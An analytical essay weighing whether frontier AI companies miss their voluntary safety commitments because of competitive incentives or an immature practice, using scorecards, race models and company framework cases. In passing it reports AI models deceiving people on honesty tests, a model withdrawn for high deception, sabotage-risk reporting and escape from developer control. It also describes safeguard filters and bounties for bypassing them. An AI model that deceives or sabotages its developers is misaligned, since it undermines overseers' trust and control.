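# Systematic unreliability or growing pains? Two readings of AI companies' record of regulating themselves

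## What AI companies promised and how well they have kept it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 they have made voluntary public commitments about safety, which cover testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing the results, guarding models against theft and, in extreme cases, stopping work on a model. The companies have kept some of these commitments, kept others late or in part, and missed or withdrawn others. The record is widely seen as uneven, but people disagree about why, and the answer affects how much governments can rely on the companies' word.

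### The White House, Seoul and the companies' own policies

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. Signatories would "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour, in areas including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They would share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their significant new models. The last two promises, to research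 risks to society and to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, are looser.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They promised reports for "all new significant model public releases" but set no deadline for publishing them. In the September 2023 version, promises about particular models apply only to new models more powerful than the company's best existing one.

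The second round of promises came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text in the policy archive AGORA, is more demanding than the earlier White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Finally, it agreed to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing its models.

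People who welcomed the deal expected different things from it. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

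A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is typical. A model reaches it if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development.

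METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, of which nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The thresholds have had some effect. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

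Outsiders often find it hard to check a framework, though. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. They also thought low scores might be natural in such a young field.

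### Breaches, late deliveries and revisions

A shortfall is any gap between what a company promised and what it did. Treating all shortfalls alike makes the record look either worse or better than it is, so it helps to distinguish a few kinds.

A breach is a failure to meet a commitment in force. The clearest case is the failure to publish the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, because that promise had a deadline. In November 2025, nine months after the French summit, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Comparing METR's list with the signatories shows that the eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of them might answer that the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the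 most advanced ones, and that they build none. That answer isn't absurd, but it seems weak from a company that signed a promise to publish a document by a certain date.

Late or partial delivery is harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April. A six-page card came out about three weeks after the release. The campaign group PauseAI noted in its timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, that the card first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, after an update, and did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

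That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google DeepMind's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Google has a case on the timing of the card, since the White House text sets no date for publication. Its case is weaker on the Seoul promise to explain how governments take part in assessments. In April it did not answer reporters who asked whether the British or American safety institutes had tested the model, and it named the British one only in its August statement to Fortune.

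Outsiders could not tell what had caused the delay. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, offered Fortune two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had access. The first would be much more serious than the second.

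OpenAI, too, published the report for its Deep Research system weeks after launch. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Whether that decision fell short of the company's promise depends on which models one takes the promise to cover.

A revision is a change to the text of a commitment or framework, and it can strengthen or weaken it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers had added sections during 2025 on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and on models that copy themselves. Additions like these are not shortfalls, but a revision is one when it withdraws a promise before the promise falls due, as when Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready. The Seoul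 text allows companies to change their approach if they tell the public and give their reasons, so a company can follow the rules on revision and still promise less than before.

### A scorecard for the White House commitments

Examples alone can't show how common shortfalls are. The fullest attempt to count them is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 White House signatories. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. The indicators include whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

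That made 480 pairs of company and indicator. The researchers considered only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13%, and earlier signatories generally did better than later ones. The averages for each commitment vary even more:

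| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% |

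The watermarking figure at the top overstates how well the companies did. Many of them earned full marks because they make no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

At the bottom, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and nobody got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. (A preprint copy of the paper gives 23% for this commitment in places. The difference appears to come from its tables, which award Palantir full marks while the text lists Palantir among the zeros.)

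Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only when they found published documentation that it had done what the indicator describes. A zero can therefore mean either that the company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged anyone to publish. Companies have an obvious reason for discretion about model weights, since a detailed account of how they are protected can help a thief. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own, so the promise hardly suited them.

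The researchers conceded most of this but did not accept it as a full excuse. At least one company had publicly documented each of the three security practices, so the others could probably say more without endangering anything.

The scoring can also err in the companies' favour. Where a promise was vague, the researchers credited any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that cut against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's full marks for offering bounties for reported flaws are also open to doubt. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded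 problems with its models. OpenAI may have widened the programme before the later scoring, or the rubric may have been easy to satisfy. The 52% figure measures how much compliance the companies have made visible, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

Inspectors with access to the companies could narrow that range, but there are hardly any. Bengio and colleagues concluded that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks "remain limited", partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. They listed how well companies meet their voluntary commitments as an open gap in the evidence, and they cited only one study for their own remark that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly. More than 100 experts produced the synthesis, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries, so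 the gap is unlikely to be an oversight.

### Two readings of the record

On the structural reading, AI companies fall short of their voluntary commitments because their incentives work against keeping them. A company that delays a release or discloses a weakness puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. On this reading, more practice will not solve the problem, and companies will keep breaking promises that put them at a disadvantage until someone outside the company can check whether they comply and punish them if they don't.

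On the growing-pains reading, companies have fallen short because self-regulation is new and they signed loosely worded promises before anyone had worked out how to test for a dangerous capability or what a safety report should contain. If so, they should keep more of their promises, including the harder ones, as methods and shared standards mature.

Both readings predict plenty of shortfalls in the first few years, which is why listing shortfalls does so little to decide between them. A fact favours one reading only if it is likelier under that reading than under the other. In the notation of probability, what counts is the ratio

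P(fact | structural) / P(fact | growing pains).

A ratio well above 1 favours the structural reading, a ratio well below 1 favours growing pains, and a ratio near 1 does not help decide between them, however bad the fact looks. Gemini's late model card probably falls near 1. A company racing its competitors would publish late, and so would a company whose safety staff had not yet learned to keep pace with its product launches. Either reading could also explain the average of 52%.

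The 17% score on model weights seems to fit the structural reading better, since security of this kind costs money and customers rarely see it, but the score may partly reflect what companies left undisclosed. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. If most of the 11 zeros reflect silence, the score is weak evidence about incentives to cut corners on security, and nobody has published the evidence that would show how many do.

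## The case that the shortfalls come from incentives

A company can get a decent published score on security while its actual security is weak. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or any of hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Yet OpenAI was one of the three companies that did best on model weights in the scoring by Wang and colleagues. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gives no dates for the gaps, so some may have come before the White House commitments of July 2023. Saunders is also a single witness, who resigned because he had lost faith in the company. But he blamed OpenAI's priorities rather than its inexperience. He said the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over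 rigor" and that the incentives to do so applied to the entire industry.

Saunders was one of four insiders at that hearing, as Hendrix (2024) records in *Transcript*. Another was Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, said that even companies "trying hard to do the right thing" have a strong incentive to move as fast as they can. Some of them, she said, do only as much safety work as fits before a set launch date, when they should wait to launch until they meet a safety standard. She had learned on the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

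Toner also said that the science of measuring AI risk is extremely immature and that companies have no clear idea how much testing is enough. The growing-pains reading relies on both points, and launch dates might well dictate safety work in a young field even without much competition. But a company that doesn't know how much testing is enough could wait until it does. Toner complains that the companies keep raising money and building more capable systems anyway, and inexperience alone doesn't explain that.

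### When keeping a promise pays

The argument is easier to examine as a comparison of costs. Suppose that a promise falls due. Keeping it costs the company C, which covers staff time, delayed sales and any ground lost to rivals. Breaking it saves C but carries a risk. Let p be the chance that outsiders find out, S the penalty that a regulator or court then imposes, and R the value of the reputation the company loses. On average a breach costs p × S plus p × R, so a company that looks only at money keeps the promise as long as

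C ≤ p(S + R).

In an invented example, p is 0.5, S is zero and R is $400 million. The right-hand side is then $200 million, and the company will bear any cost up to that amount. It publishes a safety report that costs $5 million to prepare but refuses to delay a model when the delay would cost $2 billion, even if it made both promises in the same document.

In this example, inspectors who caught every breach would raise p to 1 and the limit to $400 million, still far less than the delay costs. If p stayed at 0.5, a regulator would need a penalty of $3.6 billion to make the delay worth accepting. Combining inspection with penalties could reduce the fine needed to $1.6 billion.

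The structural reading therefore predicts that companies will usually keep promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a model card. Ben Buchanan, then the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish one with each major new system. Miller (2024) reported the remark in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* and also collected progress updates from six of the seven original White House signatories. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about six months after Buchanan spoke, suggests that companies can be late in keeping even an easy promise when they are in a hurry to launch.

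David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". Sarah Myers West of the research group AI Now said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL in October 2026 that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". Neither remark fits easily with an average score of 52%. The critics' case is stronger if they claim only that companies keep the promises that require little sacrifice and drop those that require a lot. The ones they drop would then include stopping work on a dangerous model, which is the promise the public would most need them to keep.

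Incentives can produce these shortfalls without anyone acting in bad faith. Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the trouble arises "not because the people involved are negligent" but because of the system they work in. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked at Microsoft and Google, told the same Senate hearing that promotions and raises push employees to get new AI products out. If a company rewards people for shipping, they can cut a few days of testing here and there without anyone deciding to break a promise.

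### What rivals do to the cost

So far C has been a fixed number, but for a promise to slow down, C depends heavily on what competitors do. A company that pauses when everyone else does loses some time, but if it pauses alone, it may lose its lead, its customers and its next round of investment.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of the problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

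The number of teams is n. Skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a large μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's skill and all teams have chosen the same s. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

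- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. That costs it ε/n.

The teams stop reducing safety when the gain from reducing it further equals the harm, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(en) whenever μ is less than en. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams had both chosen full safety, each would have had the same even chance of winning, with no disaster.

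Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They assumed that companies are motivated only by profit. They did not find this plausible, but it gives a worst case, because other motives, such as a wish to avoid harming people, would mostly push companies towards more care. They also acknowledged that being first might not bring much advantage, which would weaken the race.

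A collective action problem would explain why a company might refuse to commit to a measure alone but still ask for a law requiring it, since the law would slow its rivals too. Miller reports that in November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, said mandatory safety testing of powerful models would be needed within the next year or so. Harris advised scepticism about such statements, having watched technology companies work behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills in California.

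Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated how much rivalry could discourage AI labs from slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early, where a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. If a common rule slows everyone together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A lab in a race requires 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Of those, 0.25 makes up for getting the money later, another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize.

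A voluntary pledge to go slowly would therefore not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan also calculates what happens if one lab keeps such a pledge anyway. Its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes into research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under a common rule it would fall to 6%, so the single lab's restraint achieves about 27% of the possible reduction. The world benefits substantially, but the lab gives up much of its chance at the prize while the others share the benefit.

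These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the real industry. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that behaviour. The 7.5 points show how strong rivalry would have to be to cause such a race. The 75% risk is also an input, taken from a published scenario. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a racing lab demands 1.7 points for a month's delay, which is still about seven times what it would accept under a common rule.

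### When restraint can hold

Competing companies can sometimes show restraint even if they care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

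When that risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome (one where neither firm can gain by changing course alone). When it is high, a race is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler game with the same pattern. Two developers each choose to play safe or to cut corners for the whole race. If d is the chance that a disaster wipes out the winnings of a developer that cuts corners, a developer can expect these payoffs:

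| | Rival plays safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Developer cuts corners | 121.6 × (1 − d) | 68 × (1 − d) |

If d is below about 0.515, a developer does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. If d is above about 0.921, it always does better by playing safe. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other, so trust becomes important. Askell and colleagues' rule for such cases is to cooperate if the expected payoff from cooperating, weighted by one's confidence that the rival will cooperate too, is higher than the expected payoff from defecting. With d at 0.7 in the table, a developer should play safe if it is at least 40% confident that its rival will.

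The middle range leaves some room for the growing-pains reading, since shared standards and a few years of kept promises could supply the missing confidence. But this works only if the disaster threatens the company itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and these firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else. A company might race ahead with an AI model that mainly endangers outsiders, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, even though the total harm would be enormous. I expect many of the risks in safety frameworks also fall mainly on outsiders.

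 The likely exceptions are risks such as a model escaping its developer's control, which could ruin the developer as well.

The models differ on whether openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own and each other's skill, because a leader with a close competitor cuts more corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present industry, because real companies watch each other and adjust from one release to the next, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once.

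### Cheap when signed, dear when due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but not when they have to carry it out. Pause commitments, such as the one in Anthropic's old framework, have this problem.

Take the invented company again, with its limit of $200 million. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a model will reach a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready, and that the resulting delay would cost $2 billion. The promise then has an expected cost of $200 million, which is just within the limit, so the company signs in good faith. Later, a model does reach the threshold early. Keeping the promise would now cost $2 billion, while the expected cost of breaking it is still $200 million. The company can break the promise without having become any less honest or any worse at testing.

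OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, which Askell and colleagues cite as a way to ease a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI gave up little by saying this in 2018, but keeping the promise would be an extraordinary step for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars depending on its own models.

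In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for its safety framework and a common name for similar ones, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, who quotes them, they reasoned that training a frontier model costs billions and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for it will not tolerate commitments that get in the way of returns. Even a company founded for safety would therefore have to behave much like any other to stay at the frontier. Nineteen months after the prediction, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and one of the policy's designers acknowledged that the old version had put pressure on its risk assessments. The prediction deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards would, but one company's reversal does not show that the rest will follow.

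Time inconsistency is also a reason to doubt that practice will solve the problem. Experience should make safety tests cheaper and better, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a delay, which grows as the models become more valuable. Saunders expected OpenAI to say it was improving, but he told the senators that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

### Who decides whether a promise was broken

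A company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold usually also decides whether the model has crossed it. Gallagher describes two disputes that show how much discretion this gives the company.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI conceded in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

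The second case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Ambiguous drafting is a fault one expects in a young practice, so the OpenAI case does little to separate the two readings. The xAI case favours the structural reading more, because the company exempted a product that failed to meet a threshold it had chosen itself and only just published.

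Outsiders could argue about these cases because the companies had published the relevant results. Where they publish nothing, p may be very low. Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. It said that the companies hold much private information about their models' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could disclose this information themselves, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking publicly.

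Outsiders still can't count on hearing from company staff. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, KSL reported. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to talk to outsiders. Hiring evaluators doesn't fully solve the problem either. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned in the same report that companies could put undue pressure on both in-house and outside evaluators.

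Race models can show how much the risk of being found out matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and take a larger share of the market, but they risk being found out in each round. If they are, customers abandon their product and they earn nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes the same assumption.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies share a market worth $100 million a round. Safety costs each of them $10 million, and a company that skips it moves one and a half times as fast. If both are careful, each makes $40 million after paying for safety. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival takes 60% of the market, or $60 million, if nobody finds out. It does better to stay careful only if the chance of exposure is more than one in three, since 60 × (1 − 1/3) = 40. The example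 leaves out any disaster and any prize for finishing first. It also assumes that a company loses all its customers if it is exposed, which is a severe punishment for a missed safety promise.

### A cheaper way out, and no penalty

A company can also avoid the cost of a promise by rewriting it. A revision is public, so the chance of discovery doesn't matter, but it usually looks better than a breach. Let V be the value of the reputation the company loses by revising. A company that can revise freely will keep a promise only if C is at most the smaller of V and p(S + R). If V is $50 million in the invented example, the highest cost the company will accept drops from $200 million to $50 million, so it will withdraw some promises it would otherwise have kept. Some revisions have other purposes, such as correcting real mistakes or adding new duties.

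As for S, a purely voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and an oversight committee on each company's board. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models. In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race, but its audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work.

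Two people with inside experience responded to the accord by calling for law. Buchanan, who helped write the White House commitments of 2023, told Sanger (2026) that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" and that the administration knew this at the time. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order, which President Trump later revoked. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies. He had praised model cards two years earlier, but one can think a promise useful and still not want to rely on it for the hardest cases. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom. With only weeks between generations of models, he saw serious safety challenges in the near term.

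A law can also leave S close to zero. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the invented example, a fine of that size raises the company's limit from $200 million to $200.5 million.

Two of the remedies that Toner proposed in 2024, licensed auditors and legal protection for whistleblowers, would raise p in the condition because they would bring more breaches to light. A third, clearer liability for harm, would raise S. She also wanted public funding for the science of measuring AI, which makes sense on either reading.

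### How much a good reputation is worth

Under this condition, companies have little reason to keep expensive promises if R is small, but R may be very large. Businesses and governments have to trust an AI company before they give it their data or let its models run their systems. Askell and colleagues accept that a company that plans far enough ahead should value its reputation for safety and its standing with regulators.

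The sums make this a serious objection. With p at 0.5 and no penalty, R would have to be $4 billion to justify a delay that costs $2 billion. Sanger reports that many on Wall Street expect Anthropic's stock market listing to value it at more than $2 trillion. Four billion dollars is 0.2% of that, and a serious broken promise could plausibly do that much damage to a company known for caution.

But the cost of delay may grow with the company. If falling behind a rival would cost a $2 trillion company 1% of its value, C is $20 billion and R would have to reach $40 billion. Customers also have to notice a breach and care about it. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of complex models well, and many of the people whom an unsafe model could harm are not customers. If every leading company has dropped the same promise, a disappointed customer cannot switch to one that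 kept it.

Concern for reputation can also discourage caution. Toner told the senators that companies can attract the best researchers only if they seem the "hottest place to do cutting-edge work". A company that delays a model may lose impatient staff, even if the delay pleases cautious customers.

None of these writers has measured R, and the public cases are mixed. Anthropic had, in Gallagher's judgement, the strongest reputation for safety in the industry, and it still gave up its pause commitment. But OpenAI ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of deception. Without independent figures, a defender of the structural reading can explain any outcome by assuming that companies break promises when keeping them would mean giving up a lot and keep the rest. The condition can be tested only if someone estimates how much a company would have to give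 up to keep a promise before the company decides whether to keep it.

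## The case that the shortfalls are those of a young practice

Calculations about costs and penalties depend on a company knowing what it has promised and when the promise falls due. People who hold the growing-pains reading think companies often can't know this. The first safety frameworks contained rules for models that nobody had built yet, so some of the rules were bound not to work as intended. On this view, companies learn which commitments are workable by trying to meet them. They then copy what worked at other companies, and legislators can write tested commitments into law.

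Companies have described their own frameworks in much the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that governance in this fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Microsoft's framework, in an excerpt that METR collected, defends its loosely drawn thresholds by pointing to a "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess the risks. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, go further and expect today's frameworks to become unfit for purpose as models improve. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they warn that the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach".

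### Thresholds that turned out to be blurred

The best evidence for this view comes from biology. Anthropic's framework set a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, much like OpenAI's "High" threshold. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) called such thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", although on paper it looks as if a model either has or hasn't crossed them.

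Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

A second threshold, for models that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher at Anthropic, has caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. As it had promised when it launched the previous model, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

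In biology, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without proof that the model needed them. That choice is more likely from a company honestly struggling with immature tests than from one trying to avoid its commitments, which could have resolved the doubt in its own favour. The research threshold is weaker evidence, because there Anthropic chose the less demanding conclusion, although it added a report to make up for its doubts.

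### What the frameworks were meant to do

How bad a shortfall looks depends partly on what one thinks the frameworks were for. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He says that he had three goals at the start:

- **Pressure inside the company.** If a company has said publicly that a model isn't safe without certain protections, it will work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing.
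- **A trial run for regulation.** Legislators can more easily require a safeguard that several companies already use or publicly support.
- **Agreement about the risks.** If companies link test results to specific dangers, they and governments have a better chance of agreeing on when models are becoming dangerous.

None of these goals requires an unbreakable promise. Karnofsky says that a large voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's original proposal even suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if stopping would leave AI development to rivals that were racing ahead. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

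The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that following it "implies that we commit to pause" the scaling of models or delay their release. According to Williams and Freund, the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment, so he has a reason to play that commitment down. His goals are a fair standard for judging whether the frameworks have been useful, but whether a company kept its word depends on what it published.

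### How Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards

Karnofsky's main example of a framework working as he hoped is a set of protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025. The company groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until then all its models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the weapons threshold or that the company could not yet place safely below it.

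ASL-3's deployment standard required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their knowledge of weapons. It listed seven criteria, including several layers of defence, attacks by testers and quick repair of any weakness. The security standard required strong protection of model weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not against states that target the company specifically.

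In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting both. It then tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell short of the weapons threshold but showed improvement on related tasks. The company decided to have the new protections ready for its next top model whether or not that model needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it launched the model with the protections as a precaution.

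The most important safeguard was a pair of filters, themselves AI models, that check what users ask and what Claude answers. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: forbidden, harmless, and possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters to tell them apart. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower checks that look for abuse afterwards, rewards of up to $26,000 for people who report a way round the filters, and exemptions for vetted users such as scientists with a legitimate need.

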